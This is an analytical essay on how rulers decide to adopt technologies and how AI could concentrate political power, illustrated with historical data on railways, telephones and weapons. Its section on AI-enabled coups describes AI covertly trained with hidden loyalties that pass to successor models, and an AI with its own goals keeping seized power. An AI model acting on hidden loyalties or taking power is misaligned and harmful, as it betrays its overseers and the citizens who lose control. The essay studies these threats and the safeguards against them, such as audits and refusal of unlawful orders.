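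Even a much greater threat would not change this decision. Adoption makes the ruler at most 1.2 times as likely to avoid invasion, so together with the extra revenue it can multiply the value of office by at most 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. Blocking remains better because 1.44 × 0.6 is 0.86, which is less than 0.9. If a ruler has a 0.9 chance of keeping office under blocking, a foreign threat can change the choice only when the chance under adoption, leaving invasion aside, is between 0.625 and 0.75.

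In the inequality *B* + *R* > *C* from the first section, the ruler's risk at home is part of *C*, and protection against a foreign rival is part of *R*. *R* is small in the model because a technology is assumed to help in war only as much as it raises output. This assumption is reasonable for railways or factories in general, but a weapon may improve a country's chances in war without raising its output. Foreign rivalry should therefore overcome rulers' fears more easily for military technologies than for civilian ones.

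### Economic losers and political losers

Older theories hold that people block a technology because it would cost them income. Skilled weavers, for example, feared that the textile machines in English factories would lower their wages, and some, the Luddites, smashed the machines. A monopolist may likewise lobby against a competitor's better product. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, call this the economic-losers hypothesis and trace it to writers including Simon Kuznets and Joel Mokyr.

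Acemoglu and Robinson argue that losing income does little to explain why a group blocks a technology unless the group also stands to lose power. People without political power cannot stop a technology, and the Luddites tried and failed. A group that is sure of keeping its power can allow the technology and tax the gains. British landowners, for instance, did not resist industrialisation even though land rents eventually fell, which Acemoglu and Robinson attribute to the landowners' secure hold on Parliament. Only groups that have power and fear losing it have both the means and a strong reason to block a technology.

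This reasoning holds only if the powerful can tax efficiently. In the 2000 paper's model, a monopolist controls the government and faces a rival with a better technology. The monopolist can tax the rival's sales, but the tax raises prices and reduces the amount sold. Suppose the monopolist is certain to stay in power, can block the technology at no cost and normally charges 25 percent above cost. The model's formulas then imply that taxing the rival earns more than blocking only if the new technology is over 25 percent more productive. If the improvement is smaller, the monopolist blocks the technology just to protect its profits.

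Economic losers therefore deserve more weight than the 2000 paper gives them. In his Nobel lecture, Acemoglu treats both mechanisms as real and expects economic losers to matter most where elites have few ways to tax or redistribute the gains. He adds that a well-organised group may be able to block a technology without controlling the state.

The two explanations predict different kinds of resistance to AI. If economic losers are behind it, a doctors' association might oppose automated diagnosis until its members' incomes are secure, and compensation could settle the dispute. Compensation would not work if political losers are behind it, because a ruling party might ban foreign chatbots even though its members' companies would profit from them.

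### Technologies that make rulers safer

Adoption does not always weaken a ruler. In a footnote to the working-paper version of *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2002) observe that rulers will always adopt a technology that raises output without making them easier to replace. The footnote does not discuss automated surveillance, so the application to surveillance below is an inference from their model.

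Suppose an AI system that searches citizens' messages for signs of protest would raise a ruler's chance of staying in office from 0.7 to 0.9. A ruler who wants to maximize expected revenue would install it even if it reduced revenue by a fifth, because expected revenue would rise from 0.7 to 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9) of current revenue. A ruler may thus reject a technology that would enrich the country and buy one that makes it poorer, in both cases because of how the technology affects the ruler's chance of staying in office.

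Rents would now encourage adoption, since a ruler with more to lose would value protection more. Rulers already certain of staying in office would gain nothing from the surveillance system, so those who feared removal would be the most eager to adopt it. A foreign threat might discourage them if surveillance reduced output and left the country easier to invade.

The inference assumes that surveillance makes a ruler harder to remove. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of watching a population, but this shows only that more rulers can afford it. Citizens might resent the surveillance enough to become more willing to revolt. The inference also assumes that the people who run the system are loyal, since a security chief who can read everyone's messages could use them to overthrow the ruler. Finally, it assumes that no court or legislature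 is strong enough to forbid the system.

The most doubtful assumption is that a ruler can use AI for surveillance without its other effects. Language models that search messages can also help independent businesses to grow and opponents to organise. If a ruler must accept all these uses together, the model predicts that the ruler will adopt AI only when the added security and revenue outweigh the new dangers.

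Rulers may therefore look for a safer form of the technology. Acemoglu notes that an elite may accept a smaller gain for a lower risk of losing power, for example by adding surveillance or by reserving new business for its own members, as Egypt's generals have done. In the simplified example, a ruler might license AI only to loyal companies. If this multiplied revenue by 1.1 and left a 0.85 chance of staying in office, its expected value would be 0.94, compared with 0.9 for blocking and 0.72 for open adoption. National statistics would then show growing use of AI, even though the ruler's opponents had no access to it.

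## Theory: how AI could concentrate political power

Rulers depend on soldiers, tax collectors, judges and the people who run their surveillance systems, any of whom may refuse to obey. Even dictators need supporters to administer the state and put down revolts, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that these supporters can abandon or overthrow a leader who displeases them. If AI could do their work, the leader would no longer need their consent. Researchers have built several theories on this idea, but they disagree about who would end up with the power.

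### Coups with few supporters

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, consider how a small group might use AI to seize power illegally. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Today, a small group cannot seize a state without the cooperation of many other people, who may refuse.
2. AI will become able to do the work of those people, including soldiers, officials, hackers and strategists.
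3. A small group could gain control of such AI, openly or secretly, while nobody else has anything to match it.
4. Therefore, a small group could seize power in cases where it would fail today.

Automation could make coups easier long before an army can do without people, because fewer people would be able to refuse orders. Suppose an order to arrest the members of parliament needs the cooperation of 100 officers, each of whom is 95 percent likely to obey. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is about 0.6 percent (0.95^100). If AI that always obeys replaces 90 of them, the chance rises to about 60 percent. The true figures would differ, because officers in real coups often side with whoever seems to be winning, and plotters can survive some refusals.

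Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways of gaining control, which suit different people.

| Mechanism | How it works | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to a leader | The leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI trained to follow the leader's orders | Presidents, prime ministers and generals |
| Hidden loyalties | Someone trains AI to serve them in secret while it appears to do its official job | Senior staff of AI companies, other insiders, foreign spies |
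| Exclusive access | A few people use capabilities that nobody else has, for example in hacking or weapons design | Heads of AI companies, and officials with access to unreleased models |

The first mechanism favours existing elites, because only someone who already commands an army can lawfully order its automation. Hidden loyalties could instead give power to an engineer who has never held office. These loyalties might also persist, because an AI system that helps train its successors could pass its loyalty on to them. A company with exclusive access to frontier AI might not need the state's forces, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility that such a company could quickly build its own automated army.

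A reader of *AI-enabled coups* on the online forum LessWrong objected that the plotters would have to trust their AI. Few people would be left to control it, so a system with its own goals could keep the power for itself. This risk gives cautious plotters a good reason to hold back, but it offers citizens little protection, because they would lose their power whether the plotters or the AI won.

A different objection is that AI also helps the opposition. The Digitalist Papers' *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2026) argues that AI amplifies the abilities of all political actors. A challenger who cannot afford advertisements or campaign staff can use AI to produce the advertisements and talk to voters. This matters in an election, but it would not help much against an automated army. The spread of AI is a much stronger objection to the third mechanism. If rivals and open-weight developers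 can match a secret model within months, the plotters would have to achieve a great deal before they lost exclusive access.

Perhaps the best answer to the argument is that engineers can build AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, as people sometimes do. Copies of one model tend to behave alike, so a model that reliably refuses such orders would do so in every drone and office that used it, more dependably than conscripts would. Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules against AI helping with coups, along with audits to find hidden loyalties in AI systems. But a leader who plans a coup may also control what the army buys. Courts and legislatures would therefore have to impose the rules while they still had officials and soldiers willing to enforce them.

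This route would look more likely if orders passed from one person's office to armed machines without anyone else's approval, or if a model already in government use were found to have a hidden loyalty. It would look less likely if armed forces bought AI from several competing suppliers and the systems refused illegal orders in tests, no matter who gave them.

### Losing influence without a coup

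People might also lose power although nobody tries to take it from them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen through many small decisions, each reasonable by itself. Their six claims reduce to this argument:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work.
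2. Competition will lead firms and governments to replace that work with AI.
3. Institutions that no longer need people will have less reason to serve them, and people will have fewer ways to influence institutions.
4. A loss of influence in one system weakens people in the others.
5. Therefore, humanity could eventually lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps for good.

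In the United States, wages have made up about 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Firms make what households want because households have money, which they mostly earn by working. If AI took over the work, firms would have more reason to supply one another and less reason to supply households. Ideologies that ruined their communities have tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology however much it harmed people.

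The state depends on its citizens to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and write and interpret the laws. AI could reduce its dependence on them for all three, even while parliaments continued to meet and elections took place on time. Politicians might still sign the laws, but they would rely on AI for guidance on what to pass, how to word it and what existing law meant.

The fourth premise is that using one system to correct another can leave people dependent on the system making the correction. Suppose that AI puts most people out of work and the government pays everyone an income from taxes on AI companies. People can buy things again, but their security now depends on the goodwill of a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

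The second premise applies Dafoe's argument about selection to firms and countries that keep people in charge. The countries with the strongest economies could then be those whose people have the least influence. But Kulveit and colleagues also name motives that would exist even without rivals, including cheaper administration and closer control of officials.

Two papers from 2026 give competition an even smaller role. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) attributes disempowerment to institutions that treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck. As these institutions delegate more to AI, people lose the skills they no longer practise, until nobody can challenge the decisions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even a single AI agent that aims only at people's welfare may rationally leave them with nominal authority. If either argument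 is right, a treaty that ended the race between companies or states would not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

This kind of disempowerment would not necessarily benefit existing elites. A minister who approves whatever the AI drafts has also lost influence, as has a chief executive who cannot understand the company's decisions. Power would be concentrated only in the sense that most humans had less of it. This danger differs from dictatorship, but preventing one could cause the other, for example if a government took sweeping control of the economy to keep humans in charge.

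The main criticism from 2026 is that people would fight back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and treat society as passive. Jedlička expects workers who lose their jobs to organise against AI, and people whose living depends on AI to form an opposing bloc. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may organise more effectively than weavers did in the past. Hollywood's writers have already gone on strike to demand rules on AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union has strong protections for workers and China's Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI.

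These points make a smooth, worldwide slide into powerlessness much less likely, but they do not show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička cites the Luddites and the Swing rioters, who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, but acknowledges that their direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and AI may change that. Kulveit and colleagues add that police with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it early. The case for resistance is therefore strongest in the near future, while most industries still depend on human workers.

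According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Dependence on AI is not enough. For example, a city that lets AI allocate its housing is not permanently disempowered if it could realistically take that decision back.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring labour's share of national income, the proportion of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of legislation. A falling labour share would support the first steps of their argument, but it would not by itself show that voters had lost influence. Failed attempts to reverse AI adoption would be better evidence, for example if a parliament voted to restore human judges but the courts could no longer work without AI. It would count against the theory if governments regularly withdrew AI from public services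 after scandals with little difficulty.

### The comparison with oil

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion by way of an older theory in political science. A rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxes from its citizens. Many such states neglect their people, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect income from AI to have the same effect:

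1. Governments and companies invest in people for two reasons: people's work brings in taxes and profits, and people can threaten their hold on power.
2. Once AI does the work, schools and wages will no longer bring a return.
3. AI will also help those in power to deal with threats.
4. Therefore, they will stop investing in people, who will become poor and lose their bargaining power.

They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, which gives a government some reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people for its army and civil service. Competition between states adds to the pressure, because a country that taxes its AI companies to pay everyone an income may fall behind one that does not.

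However, the historical evidence is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income, just over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same autocrat for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute such differences to the threat of revolt. In Oman, the threat was serious enough for the ruler to buy off the population with public services.

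Norway did better still. It gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil, and its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found the oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with relatively high levels of democracy avoided this. These cases suggest that income from a resource harms people mainly where they had little power to begin with. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on LessWrong went further and rejected the usual account of the resource curse altogether, though the cases don't require that conclusion.

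The argument is weaker for established democracies. According to the first premise, people matter to a government either because they produce or because they can remove it, and voters can still remove a government after losing their jobs. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them. Drago and Laine could reply that pensioners have the support of workers who expect to grow old themselves. Pensioners' votes also count only because soldiers and officials respect election results. The intelligence curse therefore threatens a democracy mainly if the first argument, about coups, is also correct.

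The argument is stronger for autocracies. Drago and Laine think the Omani solution would fail there, since a ruler with advanced surveillance and drones would have less to fear from a revolt. They also argue that even if parents still want human teachers, a government that gains nothing from educated workers has little reason to pay for schools.

Drago and Laine disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about whether the rich would keep their advantage once AI outperforms the most talented people. Money cannot easily buy talent today, because gifted people are hard to identify and may not want the job. If AI outperforms them, anyone with enough money can buy copies of the best worker. Drago and Laine conclude that people who are rich when such AI arrives will keep a permanent advantage. Kulveit and colleagues cite a counterexample from Beren Millidge: the English landed aristocracy entered the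 industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Old fortunes would likewise shrink in relative terms if AI companies grew much faster than the assets that make up those fortunes. To keep their advantage, the rich would also need a state willing to protect their property.

Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes brought in 11.5 percent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while Saudi Arabia got about 75 percent of its revenue from oil. A shift from income tax to taxes on AI companies would suggest that the first stage had begun. Norway's experience with oil shows that such a shift need not end badly, so a better test is whether governments with growing AI revenue cut spending on schools and health. The comparison with oil states is also weaker for countries that import their AI. They might lose income tax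 while the profits went abroad, leaving their rulers without a new source of rent.

### From a small lead to dominance between states

Another route concentrates power in one country. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and that the leading country might pull away from the rest:

1. AI research effort is growing far faster than human research effort, and will probably match it within two decades.
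2. After that, AI will greatly speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself.
3. This will make economic growth accelerate over time.
4. When growth accelerates, a country that is further along the same path gets proportionally further ahead.
5. Therefore, a small lead in AI could become economic dominance, and perhaps political dominance too.

For the first premise, the paper estimates that total AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year in early 2025, because models were improving and there was more computing power to run them. The supply of human researchers grows by about 4 percent a year.

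The second premise uses a standard equation from growth economics. If *S* is research effort and *A* the level of technology, technology grows at a rate proportional to *S*<sup>0.75</sup>/*A*<sup>2.4</sup>. Doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 68 percent, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Doubling the level of technology cuts the rate to about a fifth for the same effort, because researchers have already found the easier ideas. With these exponents, making a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold. In the paper's conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold every year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which is enough for more than 300 years of progress.

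But fast growth does not necessarily widen a lead. If effort keeps growing fivefold a year, the same equation eventually gives technology a constant growth rate of about 65 percent a year. The leader's technology level would then stay about 65 percent above that of a country one year behind. The third premise requires growth that keeps getting faster, for instance because better AI designs still better AI at an increasing rate.

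The paper illustrates this with a toy example in which a follower's economy at time *t* is *e* to the power of *t*². The leader follows the same path a fixed time *c* ahead, so the ratio between them is *e* to the power of 2*ct* + *c*². The paper sets *c* to 1, and the last two columns of the table below add smaller leads.

| Time | Follower's economy (start = 1) | Leader's relative size, *c* = 1 | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 0.1 |
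|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 20 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 55 | 148 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 8,103 | 1,097 | 26 | 1.8 |

In the paper's example, the leading country starts with an economy 2.7 times as large as the follower's, which is already a large lead. A country that starts 1 percent ahead is still less than twice as large as the follower after the follower has grown 8,000-fold. Small leads grow in this example, but they bring dominance only if the acceleration lasts a very long time.

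The follower also reaches every level that the leader reached, but later. If growth runs into a physical limit, the follower catches up unless the leader has used its head start to prevent this. The paper suggests that the leader could, for example, buy up rare minerals, file patents on a huge scale, shape international rules or claim resources in space. As a precedent, it describes how Russia used better military technology to expand its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900.

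Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) concludes that the leading country in AI might eventually produce more than 99 percent of world output without attacking anyone, but only if it tried hard to do so. The analysis sets aside whether others would intervene by force, which is a large omission. A nuclear-armed state that expected to become powerless might well threaten war while it still could, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists this as a danger.

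Another reason for doubt is that Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both eroded as others copied the technology, according to *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay that introduces a RAND report of the same name. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that appeared to match leading American ones despite export controls on chips. In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one participant argued that stopping technology from spreading in this way would take a large, coordinated effort. Another replied that leaks and spying happen at a human pace, so if a country advanced at 100 times the normal speed, a secret that took a year to leak would be a century out of date by normal standards.

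That reply works better for machine designs than for AI. Stealing a model's parameters gives a follower both the result of the leader's research and a system that can immediately do more research. The follower would still need chips to run many copies, and laboratories and factories to use what they discover. The RAND essay makes a related distinction between matching a rival's models and matching its economic results. The report itself, Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models how a temporary lead might turn into economic dominance.

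Physical work could also slow the leader down. Drug trials take time, and a million AI researchers cannot run more experiments than their equipment allows. The paper acknowledges that this would make progress slower than its equation implies. But it argues that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so mathematics and software could advance quickly while medicine lagged. To dominate economically, however, a country must also build mines, power stations and factories. An authoritarian rival that saved more and ignored environmental rules might build them faster and overtake the leader.

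The theory would have its clearest support if a leading country's economic growth rate rose year after year while its rivals stayed the same number of months behind in AI but fell further behind in output. Steady growth, even at a high rate, would count against the theory, as would rivals' economies keeping pace with the leader's. A single event such as DeepSeek's release is weak evidence either way, because it provides information about the gap between models rather than between economies.

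## Historical data: whether rivalry between states speeds adoption

If foreign threats push rulers to accept technologies they would otherwise block, technologies should spread faster when states have more to fear from each other. Language models are too recent to test this over a long period, but records on railways, telephones, tractors and other machines cover two centuries. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad (2021) used these records to ask why many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others. They do not try to explain why one country adopts faster than another.

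The seven largest industrial economies did about 84 percent of the world's research and development in 1995. Most other governments mainly decide whether to admit foreign inventions. They can speed up adoption with subsidies, or slow it down with import restrictions, monopolies and safety rules.

### A government between lobbies and foreign rivals

In Milner and Solstad's model, a government chooses how strongly to support a new technology, from 0 (it blocks the technology) to 1. Firms that profit from the old technology offer the government money or votes to limit its support, and consumers offer the same to increase it. Adoption also makes the country stronger.

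The country then enters a dispute with another state with probability *p*. The opponent's strength is equally likely to fall anywhere within *γ* of the average, so a large *γ* means power is very unequal. If one side is much stronger, the other backs down. If they are closely matched, both escalate and suffer losses from doing so, and the stronger side is more likely to win. Defeat harms the government, firms and consumers.

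Extra strength helps only if it changes how a dispute ends. When power is very unequal, most opponents are too strong or too weak for a small gain to matter. In the model, each unit of extra strength is worth *p*/(2*γ*) to each of the three actors, where *γ* is higher when power is more unequal. If *p* is 0.2, this value doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 when *γ* falls from 1 to 0.5. As this value rises, the government supports the technology more, partly for its own safety and partly because firms have less reason to fight something that helps to defend them.

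The opposition in this model comes from economic losers, so the political replacement effect does not apply. A more equal distribution of power raises *R* in the inequality *B* + *R* > *C*.

### Measuring how unequal power is

Milner and Solstad measure inequality of power with the system concentration index. A state's share of world power, *π*, is the average of its shares of six totals: population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy consumption. With *n* states, the index is

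√[(Σ*π*² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)]

where Σ*π*² is the sum of the squared shares. If two states have 0.5 each, the squares add up to 0.5, which equals 1/*n*, so the index is 0. If they have 0.9 and 0.1, the squares add up to 0.82, and the index is √(0.32/0.5) = 0.8. The index would be 1 if one state had everything. In practice it stayed between 0.22 and 0.42 over the two centuries.

The index measures rivalry only indirectly, because two equal allies score the same as two equal enemies. Milner and Solstad defend it by showing that years of low concentration had more wars, more military spending and more militarised disputes, meaning threats, displays or uses of force between states. According to their *Online Appendix*, the index accounts for 31 percent of the variation in the number of disputes but only about 1 percent of the variation in the share of states that entered one. The number of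 states has grown, which tends to raise the count of disputes even if the typical state is no more likely to face one. The index is therefore a poor guide to how threatened a typical government was.

### The main result and the order of events

The data cover 20 technologies in nearly 160 countries from about 1820 to 2008. Each of the 82,567 observations in the main analysis is one year's growth in one country's per-person use of one technology. A technology is excluded once its use begins to fall in the country that uses it most, so that replacing telegrams with telephones does not count as a failure to adopt.

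A fall of one standard deviation in the index, from 0.28 to 0.24, was associated with a rise in the average growth of a technology's use from 4.26 to 5.6 percent a year. At the faster rate, use doubles in about twelve and a half years instead of sixteen and a half. The estimate controls for war, civil war, how democratic the country was, and how widely nearby countries used the technology. The association holds for major and minor powers, and inside and outside Europe.

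Cause and effect might also run the other way, with faster adoption changing the distribution of power. Daniel Drezner argues in *Technological change and international relations* (2019) that the two affect each other. Milner and Solstad therefore ran Granger tests, which check whether past values of one series improve predictions of another beyond those based on the second series' own past. Changes in concentration over the previous one to four years helped predict adoption, but past adoption did not help predict concentration.

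This makes simple reverse causation less likely, at least over a few years. But a third factor would produce the same result if it affected concentration first and adoption later.

### Sweden's first railways

Milner and Solstad studied Sweden to see whether governments reason as the model assumes. By 1853 its parliament had rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years, and Count Adolf Eugene von Rosen had twice failed to build them with private money. Earlier state projects such as the Göta Canal had lost money. Some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera, and large landowners feared the political effects of industrialisation.

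The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, a month before Sweden's parliament met. Sweden did not fight, but a war among Britain, France, Russia and the Ottoman Empire made Europe look much less safe. Parliament soon approved large public investments in railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later oversaw the funding as finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. Nils Ericson, a naval colonel, planned the main lines with defence in mind. By the early 1870s railways took almost 15 percent of government revenue.

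The timing is good evidence that fear of war mattered. Speakers in parliament already took the military usefulness of railways for granted, so the war had not revealed a new use for them. But railways also cut freight rates by more than half, and supporters had wanted them for decades. The war may have given these supporters an argument that won over enough doubters, in which case *R* settled a decision in which *B* was already large.

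The case gives less support to the index. Concentration fell by a third of a standard deviation between 1845 and 1853, which by the main estimate would speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point a year. The Swedish parliament reacted to a war, not to a slightly more even distribution of steel and soldiers among states. Milner and Solstad also chose the case to illustrate their theory, and did not compare it with a country that felt equally threatened but refused to build.

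### One number a year

The 82,567 observations provide less information than their number suggests, because the index has a single value for the whole world each year. This gives at most 188 independent observations of the index, and fewer in practice because neighbouring years are similar. The main analysis allows for links between years within each country's record for a technology, but not for links between countries in the same year, such as the depression's effect in 1930 on both telephones in France and tractors in Canada. Its estimates are therefore less precise than reported.

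Milner and Solstad also ran a fairer test, using the worldwide average of adoption for each year. The table converts their estimates into the effect of a 0.04 fall in the index, about one standard deviation.

| What the analysis also takes into account | Rise in world adoption growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.4 |
| Average level of democracy | 0.9 |
| Number of recent inventions | 0.8 |
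| World military spending | 0.8 |
| Adoption growth in the previous year | 0.3 |

All five estimates are statistically significant, but adding a single variable removes between a third and four-fifths of the effect. The reduced estimate of 0.3 understates the long-run effect because adoption growth changes slowly. By the same estimates, the effect of a lasting fall in concentration would build up to about 1.4 points over several years. But the evidence for this is thin, because the standard error is almost half the size of the estimate and the effect disappears if the number of possible great-power coalitions replaces the index.

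War could explain the link between the concentration of power and technology adoption, since it redistributes power and changes what countries build. The link remains when Milner and Solstad control for countries at war, the Cold War and the five years after each world war. They do not control for world trade, which grew quickly in the later nineteenth century while power was becoming less concentrated. Cheaper shipping would have spread machines even among states that did not fear each other.

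The spread of industrialisation is harder to rule out as an explanation for the link. The spread of factories from Britain to Germany, Russia and the United States both raised adoption and made power more equal. The index also includes steel and energy, which partly measure the use of technology. The link survives when Milner and Solstad leave out steel and energy, and when they leave out each country's own contribution to the index. But industrialisation also enlarges cities and military budgets, which remain in the index.

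If a more equal distribution of power speeds up adoption, the reason may be easier supply rather than fear. Milner and Solstad acknowledge that several competing powers find it harder to keep a technology to themselves than one or two dominant powers do, so a small country may adopt faster because more sellers are willing to supply it. They expect this effect to be important for the most advanced technologies, including chipmaking equipment, and think their own theory may fit those technologies less well. Their theory may therefore be a weak guide to AI, which depends on computer chips made with that equipment.

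If fear is the reason, the link should be stronger for technologies that help in a war. Leaving out televisions and cash machines strengthens it by about 20 percent, as Milner and Solstad predicted. But leaving out transport other than railways strengthens it by almost 40 percent, which does not fit the prediction, because trucks, ships and aircraft are among the most useful technologies in war.

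Military spending by neighbours and great powers is the study's most direct measure of the threat to a particular country. Countries adopted technology faster when this spending grew faster, but a one-standard-deviation change made a difference of less than 0.4 percentage points a year, compared with 1.3 for concentration.

### Established industries that resist

Milner and Solstad assume in their model that firms with old technologies can persuade governments to hold back new ones. In *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2005) tested this idea on 20 technologies in 23 advanced economies between 1788 and 2001. They had no records of lobbying, so they looked for its effects.

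They reasoned that a lobby needs both a motive and a government that it can easily persuade. Telegraph companies had a motive to obstruct the telephone, but nobody had a comparable motive to obstruct the first newspapers. Persuasion should be easier where the regime is military or undemocratic, where courts are ineffective, and where the legislature can pass whatever laws it chooses. If lobbies affect adoption, these conditions should slow the adoption of technologies that have an established predecessor and have no effect on others.

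Comin and Hobijn's estimates mostly fit this pattern. The figures below show how each condition changes the level of use, measured mainly in logarithms. The last column is the sum of their estimate for technologies without a predecessor and their estimate of the difference between the two groups.

| Condition | No established predecessor | Established predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| Military regime | +0.12 | −0.57 |
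| Legislature freer by one point (scale 0–3) | +0.11 | −0.12 |
| Courts more effective by one point (scale 0–10) | +0.01 | +0.12 |
| More democratic by one point (scale 0–10) | −0.11 | +0.03 |

For a technology such as the telephone, −0.57 means about 43 percent less use per person under a military regime. Comparing two groups of technologies is more convincing than simply comparing countries. Poverty or bad government might slow all technologies, but it is harder to see why they would mainly slow those with predecessors.

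Under the theory, democracy should make no difference to the adoption of technologies without a predecessor, yet these technologies were significantly less common in more democratic countries. This unexplained effect accounts for most of the gap between the two groups. The measure of courts is also crude, because it applies ratings from the early 1980s to the whole period.

Comin and Hobijn attribute 50 percent of the observed variation in the diffusion of technologies with predecessors to lobbies. That figure is probably too high, because when they added the four differences between the groups to their analysis of all 20 technologies, the share of variation it explained rose only from 22.5 to 24 percent.

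Comin and Hobijn's choice of which technologies have predecessors is also debatable. They class railways as having none, but in a 2006 revision of *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* they blame canal interests for delaying railways in China. Junk owners, and officials who profited from shipping rice taxes by canal, had reasons to resist, and opponents blew up bridges and withheld permits. By 1899 China had 829 kilometres of track, while Spain, a far smaller country that was also undemocratic for much of the period, had about 13 times as much. Spain had no navigable rivers and so no canal lobby. The statistical results still hold when Comin and Hobijn drop any one technology.

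The revision also describes a case that fits poorly with the idea that rivalry overcomes lobbies. Japan had caught up with France in telephones per person by the early 1930s. The military then controlled the government from 1932 to 1945, a period of intense rivalry and war, and Japan fell behind again until about 1960. Comin and Hobijn attribute this to domestic producers, who lobbied for limits on foreign ownership and investment, which cut off newer foreign equipment. The war must also have diverted materials and destroyed lines. Still, Japan may be a case in which fear of foreigners made *R* negative.

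### Weapons before the Industrial Revolution

Foreign rivalry should have its clearest effect on weapons. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) studied 46 military technologies in 373 societies across 35 regions, each about 100 kilometres square, over almost 10,000 years. They recorded which technologies each society used, including types of metal, projectile, armour and fortification, and combined these records into a score for each region in each century. They then tested which conditions in one century predicted the score in the next.

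Four conditions stood out besides the region's previous score:

- the spread of iron and mounted warfare
- the size of the world's population, since more people produce more inventions
- closeness to the Silk Routes, the trade routes that linked East and West Eurasia
- a language related to those of well-armed societies

Farm productivity had a weaker and less reliable effect. A society's own population, territory, administration and infrastructure had no consistent effect once the analysis included the other conditions. Arabia, for example, had only small-scale societies in the early first millennium, but it adopted much of the Eurasian set of weapons around 300 CE, as trade tied it more closely to the Roman and Persian empires. Size alone did not put large states further ahead in military technology, which counts against the idea that the already powerful always get new weapons first.

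Turchin and colleagues suggest that competition explains the importance of iron and cavalry. Nomads from the Eurasian steppe attacked farming societies on horseback with powerful bows, and these societies had to copy them or build better armour and walls. Their neighbours then faced the same choice. The pattern fits military-economic adaptationism. It persists when horses and metals are left out of the score, so counting them does not by itself explain it.

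However, the study does not measure competition and leaves direct measures, such as the intensity of wars with outsiders, to later research. The Silk Routes carried goods and ideas as well as armies, so closeness to them may have helped societies learn about weapons without making them feel more threatened. If fear of well-armed neighbours were the main cause, a region's score should have risen after nearby regions armed themselves, but geographic closeness had no significant effect of this kind.

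World population has the same problem as the concentration index. It has one value per century for all 35 regions, and it mostly rose, so it may stand in for other things that grew over the same millennia. The score also combines invention with adoption, and it rises if an empire conquers a region and brings its own weapons. Because the data are in hundred-year steps, they cannot show whether a ruler copied a neighbour's cavalry or was overthrown by it, and only copying would show that rivalry persuades governments to adopt.

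## Historical cases: who gained from earlier technologies

Individual cases can show who held power before and after a technology arrived, so they provide a rough test of the claim that existing elites capture powerful technologies. The test must cover both whether those elites adopted the technology early and whether they still held power a few generations later, because the answers often differ.

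### Artillery and the European monarchies

By the mid-1400s, heavy guns could break the tall, thin walls of a medieval castle. Charles VII of France used them to help retake Normandy from the English in 1449 and 1450, and the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II used them to take Constantinople in 1453. Both rulers wanted to beat foreign rivals. Guns were expensive, and a king who taxed a whole country could buy more of them than a duke. Older histories therefore credit artillery with breaking the independence of the nobles and creating the centralised state.

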